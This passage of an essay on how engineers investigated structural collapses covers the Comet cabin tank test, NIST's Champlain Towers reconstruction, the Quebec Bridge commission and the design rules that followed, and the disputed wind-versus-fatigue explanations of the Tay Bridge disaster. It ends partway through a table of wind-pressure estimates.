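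After the second crash, Sir Arnold Hall, director of the government's Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE) at Farnborough, had a whole cabin tested. The aircraft was G-ALYU, known as Yoke Uncle, which had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. Engineers put the fuselage in a tank and filled both tank and cabin with water. The tank was 112 feet long, according to newsreel papers held by Learning on Screen. To simulate each flight, they pumped more water into the cabin until it reached flight pressure, then released the pressure. The rig also bent the wings to imitate gusts. About every 1,000 simulated flights, engineers raised the pressure to 11 psi as a proving test.

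The investigators put water both inside and outside the cabin. Compressed air stores a great deal of energy, so a cabin that burst while full of air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb, destroying the evidence of where the break began. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin filled with it would only split. The water outside supported the weight of the water inside, which would otherwise have strained the structure in a way that flight never does.

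After 1,830 simulated flights, or 3,060 in all, the cabin split during a proving test. The break started at the corner of a window. Algae from the tank had stained part of the broken edge, so water had been getting into a crack there for several cycles before the cabin split. The rig did not reproduce engine vibration or the jolts of landing, and Percy Walker, head of RAE's structures department, suggested that 3,060 flights in the tank might equal about 2,500 in service.

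This result changed where RAE looked for wreckage. If the Elba cabin had burst in the same way, some pieces would have been thrown clear before the rest fell and should lie farther back along the route from Rome. Trawlers searched there, and in August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two windows for radio aerials. The first split had run along the roof through the corners of these windows. Metallurgists found signs of fatigue at one corner, on the edge of a bolt hole. Paint and scratches on the wings had come from pieces of the cabin, so the wings were still in place when the cabin burst.

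The tank test and the wreck showed the same kind of failure, but it began at a side window in Yoke Uncle, the tested aircraft, and at a roof window in the Elba aircraft. The court thought the Elba fracture most probably started at a bolt hole near one corner of the roof window, but could not exclude the opposite corner, where the fracture passed through a small crack made in the factory.

RAE checked the rest of the sequence with wooden models at 1/36 scale, weighted to match the aircraft and built to break apart where the real one had. A balloon lifted them to about 830 feet, which represented 30,000 feet at the same scale. A model tumbles like the original only if the ratio of air resistance to weight is the same. The model has 1/36³ of the weight and 1/36² of the surface area, so the square of its speed has to be 1/36 of the original's, which means it has to fly at a sixth of the real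 speed. (This ignores the thinner air at altitude.) The pieces fell in the orientations that RAE had already inferred from the damage to the wreck.

### What the tank test could not prove alone

The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900, far fewer than Yoke Uncle's 3,060. Structures built to the same drawings differ slightly in sheet thickness and rivet fit, and these small differences cause larger differences in fatigue life. If life falls with the fifth power of stress, a plausible figure for illustration, a cabin with 10% more stress than another has a life almost 40% shorter. Experience suggested that the lives of nominally identical structures under high stress could vary by at least 9 to 1, so the 3.4 to 1 variation among the three Comets was within the expected range.

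Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not fully satisfied, because he thought it improbable that two cabins would both fail at around 1,000 flights if 3,060 was a typical life. The board's lawyer similarly asked Walker whether the tank test alone would have led him to expect a failure at 2,700 flying hours, according to the Press Association's *Comet Inquiry*. The objection was fair, because a single test can't show whether the specimen was typical or unusually strong. But Tye could not name another cause that RAE had overlooked. He told the court that the test made fatigue possible, and that fatigue became the most probable cause only if investigators were confident they had eliminated all the others. The court accepted this reasoning and concluded that fatigue had destroyed the Elba aircraft.

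The Naples aircraft had sunk in deep water, so investigators had no structural wreckage to compare with the tank test. RAE declined to give a definite opinion and said only that the explanation for Elba appeared to apply. The test was equally relevant to both aircraft, so RAE was less confident about Naples solely because the wreckage was missing.

The court also had to explain why de Havilland's specimen had lasted six times as long as Yoke Uncle. Before the repeated test, the company had twice taken that specimen to double the working pressure, which left the metal slightly stretched at the window corners, where stress was highest. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal. This lowered the peak stress at the corners when the cabin returned to working pressure, so the specimen resisted fatigue better than a new cabin would have. The specimen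 was also only part of a cabin, closed with a stiff bulkhead near the windows, which may have altered the stresses there. The court's technical advisers had no direct proof, but regarded the earlier overloading as at least a partial explanation.

Calculation would probably not have settled the matter. After the cabin split, RAE fixed strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, near the window corners and estimated a stress of 43,000 psi at the edge of the skin. De Havilland thought this estimate unreliable, partly because the gauges could not sit exactly at the edge. The estimate also implied a stress of 86,000 psi in the company's own double-pressure test, well above what the alloy could bear, but that specimen had survived. Yielding explains why it survived, but the explanation is convincing only to someone who understands yielding. Hall's supporting calculations were approximate,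 and he did not claim otherwise.

Yoke Uncle's cabin burst after 3,060 flights, and anyone could see that without accepting these figures. The aircraft had come from airline service with its own rivets and wear, so the evidence from its failure did not depend on any theory of how stress flows around a window. De Havilland had based its confidence on how many cycles a specimen survived, and Yoke Uncle survived far fewer. Lord Cohen, the judge who led the inquiry, visited the tank and wrote that he could not otherwise have properly appreciated the evidence. De Havilland and BOAC both accepted RAE's conclusion, and the Air Registration Board said it would now require tank tests of complete cabins.

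### Reconstruction by computer

Engineers can test an airliner in a tank, but they can't rebuild a 12-storey block of flats to make it fall again, so they test the suspect parts at full size and use a computer model to work out how a failure would spread from one part to the next. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, did this for Champlain Towers South, a condominium in Surfside, Florida. Most of the building collapsed shortly after 1 a.m. on June 24, 2021, killing 98 people.

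NIST (2026) examined two dozen possible scenarios for the Champlain Towers collapse and concluded that the failure most likely began about three weeks earlier, in the concrete deck beside the swimming pool. The deck was a flat slab resting directly on the columns of the garage below. Under too much load, such a slab can crack in a cone around the top of a column and drop, which engineers call punching shear. NIST built and tested full-scale copies of parts of the building. ENR's *NIST Report on Champlain Towers Collapse Delayed to 2026* lists the slab and column tests among NIST's reasons for delaying its report by six to seven months.

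As at Fern Hollow, engineers try to base a model's inputs on measurements and then compare its results with independent evidence. The bureau did this on a small scale at the Hyatt Regency, where it checked its model of how the fallen walkways would have moved against vibration measurements taken on the surviving third-floor walkway just before its removal.

At Champlain Towers, the calculations left six connections in the pool deck as possible starting points. Photographs and witness accounts helped NIST narrow these to two. One photograph, taken about three weeks before the collapse, shows a long crack in a planter wall near the first connection, and another from 14 months earlier shows no damage. A witness said that a nearby gate had jammed because one side had dropped by less than half an inch, and that two weeks later it had dropped by about an inch. Another witness saw water start running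 down all four sides of the column at the second connection. NIST's earlier analysis had already ranked the first connection among the weakest, so two kinds of evidence support it. Witness accounts helped NIST choose the second connection, so they can't independently confirm that choice.

The model also had to account for the deck staying up for three weeks. According to NIST, the slab sagged an inch or two and passed its load to the neighbouring columns, partly by wedging between the surrounding parts like a very shallow arch. The last car entered the garage about nine minutes before the tower fell, and nobody there reported a fallen slab, which rules out any simulation in which the deck falls much earlier. When the deck fell, it damaged two joints where it met the tower, and the failure spread into the building.

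NIST traced the weakness mainly to a design that fell far short of the codes of its day and to construction that departed from the drawings. Load added later reduced the margin further. NIST found no single event that set off the collapse and considers long-term corrosion the most likely final factor. It also says the failures could have spread through the deck by slightly different routes that fit the evidence equally well. NIST (2026) announced these findings on June 22, 2026, before finishing the final report, which is to contain the test results, modelling and recommendations. Until then, outside engineers can judge the conclusions but can't check the model inputs.

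## How did inquiries turn findings into design rules?

NIST can recommend changes after the Champlain Towers collapse, but it can't require builders to follow them. Public inquiries are in much the same position. After investigators work out what failed, a ministry, a legislature or a committee of engineers has to write a rule and make it binding.

In Britain and Canada, a minister or the cabinet usually appoints the inquiry and sets its remit. A statute may give it power to summon witnesses, hear them on oath and demand documents. The inquiry needs these powers because the people who know most about a fallen structure are often those who may be liable for its collapse.

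The choice of an inquiry's members also matters. The court that examined the Tay Bridge collapse had a lawyer, Henry Rothery, in the chair and two engineers, William Barlow and William Yolland, according to *Court of Inquiry Findings*, a page on a website about the disaster. Another engineer, Henry Law, advised the Board of Trade, the ministry that regulated railways, and a fourth, William Pole, advised the bridge's designer, Sir Thomas Bouch. The court's members agreed that the bridge's cross-bracing and its fastenings were too weak for the gale, but they wrote two reports. Rothery put most of the blame on Bouch, while Barlow and Yolland thought that assigning blame was outside their remit.

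Yolland was in an awkward position on the court because in 1869, as a Board of Trade official, he had told Bouch that the Board ignored wind on open lattice girders with spans of up to 200 feet. The legal writer Robert Shiels has argued that Yolland's presence was a procedural error.

### The Quebec Bridge commission

The Quebec Bridge was to cross the St Lawrence River with a main span of 1,800 feet, longer than any other at the time. It was a cantilever design, in which one arm would extend from each main pier back to an anchorage on the shore and another out over the water, with a separate span hanging between the two river arms. On August 29, 1907, the half-built southern side fell. According to *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*, 75 workers died and 11 of those on the span survived.

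The next day, the chief engineer of Canada's railway department advised the government to appoint three engineers to investigate under oath. On August 31, the government appointed Henry Holgate and John Kerry, both practicing civil engineers, and John Galbraith, dean of applied science at the University of Toronto. They began hearing evidence on September 9 and signed the Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) on February 20, less than six months after the collapse.

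The commissioners' legal powers were less effective in the United States, where the bridge's designers lived. American witnesses had to swear their evidence before a British consul, so the commissioners submitted written questions and waited some days for written answers. Fortunately, the designers cooperated. Theodore Cooper, the New York consulting engineer who had approved the design, wrote in a letter that the Royal Commission later printed, "May we get the truth regardless of whom it may affect."

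The government also hired C. C. Schneider, another bridge engineer, to decide whether the design or the steel already made for the northern half could be reused. He recalculated the stresses independently, and the commissioners used his figures to check those of the contractor, the Phoenix Bridge Company of Pennsylvania.

### A bridge heavier than its calculations

Designers of long bridges need to know the weight of the steel to calculate the stresses, which determine how thick the members must be, but the weight depends on that thickness. They therefore guess the weight, size the members, add up what those members would weigh, and repeat the calculation if the guess was too low.

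Peter Szlapka, the Phoenix company's designing engineer, did not recalculate the Quebec Bridge's weight in time. In April 1904 he said it would weigh no more than about 62.7 million pounds. The shipping weights later implied about 74.1 million, 18% more. The bridge's own weight produced roughly two-thirds of the stress in its main members, and the Royal Commission calculated that the extra weight raised the stress in the main chords near the piers by about 10%.

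*Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* blames Cooper for not requiring a new calculation when he lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet. But the commission's figures suggest that the company's engineers had already raised their weight estimate by 1904, though by far too little, since the company's tender for the shorter span assumed about 23,000 long tons (51 million pounds). The commissioners wrote that nobody had given them a satisfactory explanation.

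The bridge's specification already prohibited this mistake by requiring designers to assume a weight no lower than the actual one. Engineers often skipped checking this on ordinary bridges because they could predict the weight from similar ones, but no similar bridge existed. The workshops began making the chords in July 1904, and nobody appears to have calculated the weight from the drawings until at least eighteen months later. Szlapka and Cooper then decided the bridge was safe anyway.

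Cooper had left little room for such an error by allowing stresses of up to 24,000 psi under the most extreme loads. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge Collapse* puts his allowable stresses up to 9% above modern American ones. The commissioners thought the built-up plates might start to deform permanently at little more than 27,000 psi, well below the 32,000 psi that Cooper had apparently assumed.

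### The latticing

The commissioners concluded that the extra weight hastened the collapse and would have condemned the finished bridge, but that a different weakness caused the collapse. The lower edge of each arm, called the lower chord, was in compression. Each section had four upright steel ribs, side by side, about 54 inches deep. A long, thin rib squeezed from both ends bows sideways, as a ruler does, long before the steel crushes. Latticing, a zigzag of small steel bars riveted across the ribs, was supposed to make all four act as one thick column.

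Section A9L, the second from the main pier, failed first. It was 57 feet long and had a cross-section of 781 square inches. The section at the shore end of the same arm had only 301 square inches, but both had the same latticing.

If the load runs exactly along a column's axis, the latticing has little to do. If the load is at a slight angle to the axis, part of it pushes sideways and the latticing has to resist it:

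S = P × θ

S is the sideways force, P is the load, and θ is the angle in radians. The commission calculated that the most heavily loaded lattice bar took 0.54 of S, and found in tests that the connections began to slip when a bar carried about 50,000 pounds. Slipping therefore began when S reached 50,000 / 0.54, or about 92,600 pounds. The commission estimated that A9L was carrying 14 million pounds when it failed, so:

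θ = 92,600 / 14,000,000 ≈ 0.0066

This is an offset of about four and a half inches over the length of the chord. For example, the load could enter two and a quarter inches to one side of the centre and leave the same distance to the other side. A slight bend in the chord would reduce the offset needed, and A9L was probably slightly bent already.

This calculation explains the failure, but Szlapka could not have used it to decide what angle to design for. The commissioners applied several published formulas to A9L and got requirements from 0.75 to 7.04 square inches of steel in each bar. Szlapka had provided 1.15. His own method, with the geometry corrected, gave only 0.37, so three times the steel his formula required was still not enough.

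Schneider disagreed with the view that engineers had no scientific way to size latticing. He argued that they could calculate the forces accurately enough to make the latticing as strong as the column it held together. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the commissioners accepted that engineers could build a safe bridge of this span by using considerably more steel, but doubted that anyone knew how much was necessary.

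### Testing a chord

The commissioners collected 176 earlier tests of columns. The largest column tested had a cross-section of less than 33 square inches, about 4% of A9L's. Most of the tests were on wrought iron, and those that had shaped current practice were at least twenty years old. The Phoenix companies had the most powerful compression-testing machine in the world at the time, and their president had authorised any special tests the engineers wanted. They tested 78 full-sized eyebars, which work in tension, but none of the compression chords.

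After the collapse, the Phoenix Bridge Company paid for a test of a one-third-scale model of chord A9L. William Burr, an engineering professor, directed the test, and the commissioners attended. On November 22, 1907, the model broke without warning at a reading of 26,850 psi, as the rivets holding the latticing sheared. Burr subtracted the estimated friction in the machine and allowed for the model's stronger rivets, which gave about 19,000 psi. The real chord had carried about 18,000 psi when it failed. The commissioners thought the model had an easier test than the bridge because it was better made and loaded more centrally.

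The commissioners then ordered a second model with latticing about twice as strong. In January it reached 37,000 psi on the same machine before the ribs buckled, while the latticing held. This does not prove that better latticing would have saved the bridge, because the second model was shorter, had only two ribs, copied from the stiffer outer ones, and was loaded so nearly centrally that the latticing had little to resist. The commissioners therefore took the test as evidence of how strong the ribs were and said that it did not settle how much latticing a real chord needed.

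### Who was responsible

On August 27, two days before the collapse, engineers at the site measured a bend in A9L that had grown by more than an inch in about a week. One of them, Norman McLure, went to New York to consult Cooper. Meanwhile the foreman moved a heavy crane forward, and Edward Hoare, the bridge company's chief engineer, let the work continue because he feared that he would lose his workforce for the season if it stopped. Cooper believed that work had stopped. On August 29 he telegraphed the contractor's office in Pennsylvania, "Add no more load to bridge till after due consideration of facts," but the bridge fell that afternoon.

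The commissioners concluded that by then nobody could safely have saved the bridge, but better judgment might have saved the men. They attributed the collapse to errors of judgment by Szlapka and Cooper, whose ability "proved to be insufficient" for the task. They ruled out neglect, a wish to save money and ignorance of common engineering knowledge. They also wrote that Cooper deserved the complete confidence everyone had placed in him.

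That last finding is hard to accept in full, because this confidence had weakened the other checks. The government approved the drawings as a formality, and Hoare, who was nominally in charge, had no experience of large bridges. In *A Comparison of the Design for Certain Chords of the Quebec Bridge* (1908), which includes a critique of the specification, the Royal Commissioners noted that independent engineers had designed every other great cantilever they compared. They doubted that a manufacturer's employees could give such an unusual design enough attention. The three commissioners, all engineers, also advised that no major public structure should load a compression member to more than half its breaking strength, but no bridge company had to follow this advice.

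### What the replacement changed

Schneider told the government to discard the old design. He calculated that the lower chords needed at least 50% more steel. The government took over the project and appointed its own board of engineers, but the winning design again came from the contractor, this time the St Lawrence Bridge Company. The new bridge contains roughly 66,000 tons of steel, nearly twice as much as the first design, and its trusses are 88 feet apart instead of 67.

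The new bridge's diagonals form a K shape, largely because this let workers close and rivet each compression joint before adding more weight. On the first bridge, workers had left some joints in the lower chord partly open until the growing weight closed them. The new company's engineers believed that the collapse had begun at the edges of these joints, where the steel pressed hardest. The commissioners had also suspected movement at the joints, but thought the main weakness was in the latticing. Closing the joints early was a sensible precaution under either explanation. In 1916 a casting in the lifting gear broke while crews were raising the central span into place, and the span fell, killing 13 men. The bridge opened in 1917.

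The general rule for columns took longer, and no single body derived it directly from the report. American engineers had been planning new column tests before the collapse, and ASCE committees studied steel columns for many years afterwards. Today the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) requires latticing to resist a sideways force equal to 2% of the column's compressive strength. Designers no longer have to guess the angle θ in the earlier formula, because this rule amounts to setting it at 0.02, three times the angle at which A9L's latticing began to slip. An engineer named Prichard had published a similar rule in 1907, with θ at 0.015.

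The dates make it doubtful that the Quebec collapse directly inspired the founding of AISC or the American Association of State Highway Officials (now AASHTO), as writers sometimes claim. State officials founded the highway association in 1914, mainly to promote and coordinate road building, and steel fabricators founded AISC in 1921 as an industry body. The story may have arisen because both later published rules on matters raised at Quebec. There is also no good evidence for the legend that the first iron rings worn by Canadian engineers were made from the wreck. The first ring ceremony took place in 1925.

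### Five other rules

In five other cases, collapses led to design rules in quite different ways. The delay in each row is measured from the collapse.

| Collapse | Physical finding | Rule | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dee Bridge, 1847 | A cast-iron girder with wrought-iron tie bars broke under a train | A royal commission advised keeping loads below a sixth of the breaking load | About 2 years |
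| Tay Bridge, 1879 | The piers' cross-bracing and fastenings were too weak for the gale | Railway bridges must withstand a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot | About 1½ years |
| Silver Bridge, 1967 | A small crack broke an eyebar of brittle steel | States must inspect highway bridges, normally at least every two years | More than 3 years |
| Ronan Point, 1968 | A gas explosion pushed out a load-bearing wall panel, and one corner of a tower block fell | In buildings of five or more storeys, the loss of one member must not cause disproportionate collapse | Just under 2 years |
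| West Gate Bridge, 1970 | Thin plates in a steel box girder buckled during construction | British rules for designing, making and erecting box girders | Under 1 year for interim rules, about 3 for the full set |

The Dee Bridge collapse led to advice rather than law. The commission that reported in 1849 opposed laws on the form of iron structures because it feared they would hamper engineers. After the Tay Bridge report, the Board of Trade appointed a second committee, again including Barlow and Yolland, to settle what wind pressure designers should assume. Engineers still dispute what the wind did to the bridge, but designers needed a figure for wind whichever account was right.

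The Ronan Point rule gave designers a second option where the loss of a member would bring down too much of the building. They could make that member strong enough to withstand a pressure of 5 psi, a rough allowance for an explosion. *Learning from failure*, from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, also cites the tower as an example of a collapse that changed building codes.

The design rules linked to the West Gate Bridge collapse came from outside Australia. The state of Victoria held a royal commission, while the British government appointed a committee under the physicist Sir Alec Merrison. A box girder bridge at Milford Haven in Wales had collapsed four months before the West Gate, killing four people, and British engineers had many other box girder bridges to check.

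The link between finding and rule is weakest for the Silver Bridge. The shock of the collapse, more than the fracture, led Congress to order national inspection standards in August 1968, before the NTSB knew why the eyebar had broken. Inspectors could not have found the crack in the eyebar, but the standards were still useful because many states had no regular system for checking the condition of their bridges.

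### From one collapse to many structures

An inquiry can justify a rule for all bridges only if it has reason to think that others could fail in the same way. At Quebec this could be doubted, because chord A9L had fallen several feet in the storage yard when a lifting hook failed, and had needed repairs. Just before the collapse, Hoare suggested that this damage explained the chord's bend. If he was right, the lesson was to handle chords more carefully, and the design of other bridges was not in question.

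The commissioners had good evidence that the weakness came from the type of member. Two other chords, on the opposite arm, had also begun to buckle, and the latticing on the model that Burr tested failed at nearly the same stress, even though the model had never been dropped. The drop may have decided which chord failed first, but the relation between load, angle and sideways force holds for any latticed column.

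The same reasoning supports the other rules that followed from a physical finding. After the Dee Bridge collapse, the commission had cast-iron bars bent thousands of times. Bars bent a third of the way to their breaking point survived 10,000 repetitions, but those bent halfway broke in fewer than 900. Cast iron also held up many other railway bridges. The weak joints at Ronan Point were part of a factory-made panel system that builders had used in other towers. Three box girder bridges, in Vienna, Milford Haven and Melbourne, had buckled during construction within a year of each other.

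Such a rule is reliable only within the range that engineers have tested. Cooper and Szlapka took experience into account, but the latticed columns that had served well for 25 years were on much smaller bridges. Similarly, the Board of Trade's advice to Bouch covered spans of up to 200 feet, and he later lengthened eleven of the Tay Bridge's spans to 245 feet. This took him outside the advice, though it does not by itself explain why the piers failed.

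### Permanent investigators

The Quebec commission disbanded after reporting, and its members had no continuing duty to see whether anyone acted on the report. A standing board keeps its experienced staff from one investigation to the next and can make recommendations before an investigation ends. After the 2007 I-35W collapse, investigators found that some gusset plates were only half as thick as they should have been. In January 2008, ten months before its final report, the NTSB recommended that the Federal Highway Administration require owners of similar bridges to check such plates before making changes that would add significant load. The NTSB doesn't write highway rules, but the Department of Transportation must reply formally to its recommendations within 90 days. The NTSB has been independent of the department since 1975, which avoids the conflict that Yolland faced.

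Prompt publication also helps other engineers. ICE contrasts the 2005 collapse of part of a railway tunnel under construction at Gerrards Cross, England, with the 2018 collapse of a footbridge at Florida International University. An official report on the tunnel from 2010 did not become public until 2023, while the NTSB published its findings on the footbridge in 2019.

The United States had no equivalent for buildings until after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The first engineers to study the World Trade Center had little legal authority, and contractors sent much of the steel for recycling before anyone could examine it. Under the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, NIST can send a team to a major building failure, within 48 hours if possible. The team can enter the site, take evidence and obtain subpoenas if necessary. Courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits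 for damages, so witnesses have less reason to fear that its conclusions will be used against them.

NIST recommends changes, and the International Code Council, a private body, writes the model building code that most American states and cities adapt into law. After NIST's 2005 report on the towers, the council required an extra stairway in most non-residential buildings taller than 420 feet. The change appeared in the council's 2009 code, eight years after the attacks, and each state or city then had to decide whether to adopt it.

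## Why did some causes stay disputed?

A rule introduced after a collapse can last even if engineers never agree on what caused the collapse. The court of inquiry into the Tay Bridge finished within six months and its members agreed on the cause, but engineers still argue about it. The court established which part of the bridge was too weak, but not exactly how that part broke. Some engineers think a single gale overloaded it, while others think trains had been cracking it for two years.

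The Tay Bridge carried a single railway track for nearly two miles across the Firth of Tay to Dundee. Over the shipping channel, 13 spans known as the high girders gave ships 88 feet of clearance. Each pier there had six cast-iron columns in two groups of three. Diagonal wrought-iron bars called ties held the columns upright. The ties were bolted to lugs, small projections cast in one piece with the columns. Shortly after 7:15 p.m. on December 28, 1879, all 13 spans fell in a gale with a train on them, killing about 75 people. The bridge had carried passengers for 19 months.

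### What the court had to work with

The court was in Dundee within a week. It had about fifty photographs of the wreck, a scale model, and broken parts that the engineer Henry Law had collected. *The Tay Bridge Disaster*, a web page hosted by Brooklyn College, counts 120 witnesses and 19,919 questions. The nearest eyewitnesses were about a mile away in the dark, and they disagreed about which end of the bridge fell first.

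The photographs were more useful. Most of the pier platforms had been swept almost clean, but some still held bolts and lumps of cast iron of nearly identical shape. These lumps were the outer ends of lugs, so the ties had torn loose at the lugs rather than snapped.

Painters who had worked on the bridge said that it swayed when a train crossed, even in calm weather, and one had seen water spill from a pail before the train reached him. Henry Noble, who looked after the bridge, heard ties chattering in October 1878 and found that the wedges holding them tight had worked loose. He hammered strips of iron into about 150 joints without telling the designer, Sir Thomas Bouch. The ties seem to have loosened in service, because a Board of Trade inspector had seen no looseness in February 1878, when he sent six coupled locomotives across at 40 miles an hour.

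Rothery, the court's chairman, drew on all of this. In the passages Banerjee reprints, he suggested that earlier gales and fast trains had loosened the ties, so that the two groups of columns in each pier began to rack, or sway against each other, in the final storm. He thought it impossible to say whether the lugs or the bolts broke first. Each modern school can find support in his account.

### The strength of a lug

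Law sent surviving joints to David Kirkaldy, who ran a testing laboratory in London. Kirkaldy pulled them apart slowly in a 300-ton machine. Martin and MacLeod, in *The Tay Rail Bridge disaster revisited* (2004), compare his results with the design:

| Part | Load at failure, in tons |
| --- | --- |
| Tie, as the design assumed | 32.5 |
| Tie tested without lugs, average | 25.6 |
| Tie and lugs tested together, average of five | 22.2 (range 20.5 to 25.1) |
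| Pair of lugs, calculated from the strength of the iron | 59 |

The bracing was therefore about a third weaker than the design assumed. The gap between 59 and 22.2 tons is more surprising, because the iron was sound. Kirkaldy's samples broke at about 9 tons per square inch, and each pair of lugs had about 6.5 square inches of iron to resist the pull, which gives about 59 tons.

Martin and MacLeod blame the bolt holes. The foundry cast them with a taper and nobody drilled them straight, so each bolt pressed on one edge of the lug and bent it as well as pulling it. The highest stress in the lug is then:

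σ = (P / A) × (1 + 6e / c)

P is the pull, A is the area of iron, c is the thickness of the lug and e is the distance of the pull from its centre. To cut the strength from 59 tons to 22.2, the term in brackets must equal about 2.67, which makes e about 0.28 of the thickness, or a little over a quarter of an inch. That distance is plausible, but Martin and MacLeod worked it out backwards from the result and did not measure it.

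The Open University's *Mechanical tests by David Kirkaldy* attributes the loss mainly to the hole itself, which roughly triples the stress at its edge. Either effect could explain most of the weakness without fatigue, and both were probably present.

Kirkaldy's figures may still be too high. He could test only joints that had survived, and the weakest had presumably broken. Lewis and Reynolds, in *Forensic engineering* (2002), add that the tough wrought-iron bolts had time to bend and spread the load in a slow test, but would not have had time in a gust. The lugs had also been in service for two years, so the tests can't distinguish casting weaknesses from later damage. The court never called Kirkaldy to explain his results, and Law presented them instead.

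### Two reports and an old letter

The court's two reports differed over whether to assign blame, not over the cause. Rothery called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained" and blamed Bouch by name. The Spectator's *The Tay Bridge Reports* (1880) supported Rothery. It argued that a contractor could tolerate a general finding that some kind of iron was poor, but would be much more careful if the next report might name him.

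Shiels (2022), in *A Conflict of Interest at the Tay Bridge Disaster Inquiry*, argues that Yolland, a member of the court, should not have sat because he had advised Bouch on wind in an 1869 letter, and the law already held that nobody should judge his own case. The Board later invited the Scottish authorities to prosecute Bouch. The Lord Advocate refused on the ground that Bouch had acted in good faith on the defective science of the time. Shiels adds that a trial would have been compromised because Yolland would have had to give evidence.

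This objection is sound on responsibility, because the court blamed Bouch or nobody, and not the department that had advised him. It is much weaker against the physical finding. Rothery, who had given no such advice, reached the same conclusion, and Yolland would have been unlikely to find that the bridge couldn't stand the wind if he had wanted to protect his letter.

### The case for the wind

Bouch designed the bridge for a wind pressure of 10 pounds per square foot, while French and American engineers at the time were allowing 40 to 50. Martin and MacLeod built a computer model of one high pier and applied the wind and the weight of a train to it.

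Wind on a pier presses the columns on the far side down and lifts those on the windward side. The bolts that held the columns down reached only into the top two courses of masonry, because Bouch had assumed too little wind to lift them. In the model, the windward column begins to rise at about 53 miles an hour and lifts the stones with it. More of the load then goes into the ties, which fail at 66 to 68 miles an hour, within force 10 on the Beaufort scale, starting at the second level above the base. A train on the bridge adds to the danger because the extra wind force on it outweighs the steadying effect of its weight.

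Photographs taken after the collapse show lifted masonry, and in some piers the lowest level of bracing survived, as the model predicts. The bracing is stronger evidence for the model than the masonry, because a falling column might also have lifted the stones.

Martin and MacLeod also searched the weather records for Dundee. Observers rated the wind twice a day on a scale from 0 to 6. In 1,696 readings over the life of the bridge, they recorded a 6 only once, less than two hours after the collapse.

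### The case for fatigue

Lewis and Reynolds used the same court report and the same 1880 photographs, which are sharp enough to enlarge about ten times. They saw curved lines across part of the fracture on a broken lug from the twelfth pier. They interpreted these as crack-arrest lines, the equivalent of the beach marks that fatigue leaves in steel. They also found about six lugs in which one side had broken and the other had not.

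In their account, a slight kink in the track made each train lurch as it entered the high girders. The piers swayed, the joints loosened and the sway grew. The slack in the joints alone would have let the top of a pier move about four inches, not far from the two to three inches that workmen reported. Load then shifted to the ties that were still tight, and cracks grew in their lugs. On the night of the disaster, a local train crossed about an hour before the express. They think it broke many of the remaining lugs and that the heavier express then brought the bridge down.

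This explains the workmen's evidence better than the wind theory does, although the wind theory doesn't depend on that evidence. The photographs support it less strongly. Lewis and Reynolds acknowledge that the half-broken lugs may have cracked during the collapse, and an overload can easily break one side of a lug first. That leaves the arrest lines, which are clearest on a single lug that also has a casting flaw. Investigators working from a photograph can't examine the fracture surface under angled light or in an electron microscope.

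Bouch offered a third explanation, that the wind blew the train off the rails and into the girders, and the shock broke the nearest pier. William Dow, a physics lecturer, revived the idea in 1979. It does not explain why all twelve towers fell, and only the last carriage and the guard's van had the damage one would expect. Charles McKean, an architectural historian, later described the van crushing a passenger named David Jobson, but Shiels found the notes of the doctor who examined Jobson's body and saw no marks of violence.

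### Counting the cycles

Martin and MacLeod tried to test the fatigue theory by estimating how many load cycles the lugs went through. They assumed 40 trains a day for two years and four months, or about 34,000 trains, and a pier that sways once every five seconds. That gives about 74,000 cycles, a little over two per train. In tests that reverse the load each cycle, a modern cast iron of similar strength survives about a million cycles if the load stays below 47% of its breaking load. The loading on the lugs was gentler than in those tests because a tie buckles under a light push and so can only pull.

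It is possible to estimate how hard the trains must have pulled. Let P be the greatest pull on a lug as a fraction of its breaking load, and suppose the pull drops to zero between swings. The average pull and the size of the swing either side of it are then both P/2. Goodman's rule, a standard correction for loads that don't reverse, puts the fatigue limit where:

(P/2) / 0.47 + P/2 = 1

This gives P ≈ 0.64, or about 14 tons for a joint that breaks at 22.2 tons. In 2011 Lewis and his colleague Colin Gagg objected that the figure of 0.47 can drop to 0.34 for thick castings, which would lower the limit to about 11 tons. So the fatigue theory requires trains to have loaded the lugs to at least half their strength, thousands of times, in ordinary weather. Martin and MacLeod think this unlikely, but they also state that nobody can calculate the force a passing train put on a lug, so the calculation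 doesn't show that the theory is false.

They did calculate the fatigue caused by gusts, using Miner's rule:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Each n is the number of loads of a given size that the part has received, and each N is the number of loads of that size that would break it. The part should fail when D reaches 1. The calculated D was 0.07, so gusts had used up about 7% of the lugs' life.

Tom Martin later reran the calculation to answer Gagg and Lewis. *Fatigue Theory*, on his Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages, gives 16%, or 62% with the fatigue limit cut to a third of the breaking load. In this version the pier sways almost once a second, which raises the count of train-induced cycles to 370,000. Martin still considers that low, since fatigue failure near the limit typically takes one to ten million cycles.

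The change from 7% to 62% is a reason to be cautious about all of these figures. Even 62% may not be the worst case. In the new calculation, Martin assumed a joint strength of 40 tons, halfway between Kirkaldy's result and the theoretical 59, and so a limit of about 13 tons, a third of that strength. The 2004 paper used a limit of only 10.4 tons but found far less damage, so the loads or the number of cycles must have gone up. The new loads with the old limit would presumably give more than 62%.

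### How hard did it blow?

Captain Scott, whose training ship was moored close to the bridge, estimated the wind at force 10 or 11. Most accounts accept roughly that figure, but they differ very widely on how much pressure, in pounds per square foot, that wind would exert.

| Who | Pressure on the night |
| --- | --- |
| Benjamin Baker, witness for Bouch | No more than 15 |
| Lewis and Reynolds, converting force 10 to 11 | 10.5 to 14 |
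| Martin and MacLeod, upper ends of force 10 and 11 | 28 and 36 |
| Martin's web pages, force 10 and 11 with gusts | 65 and 86 |

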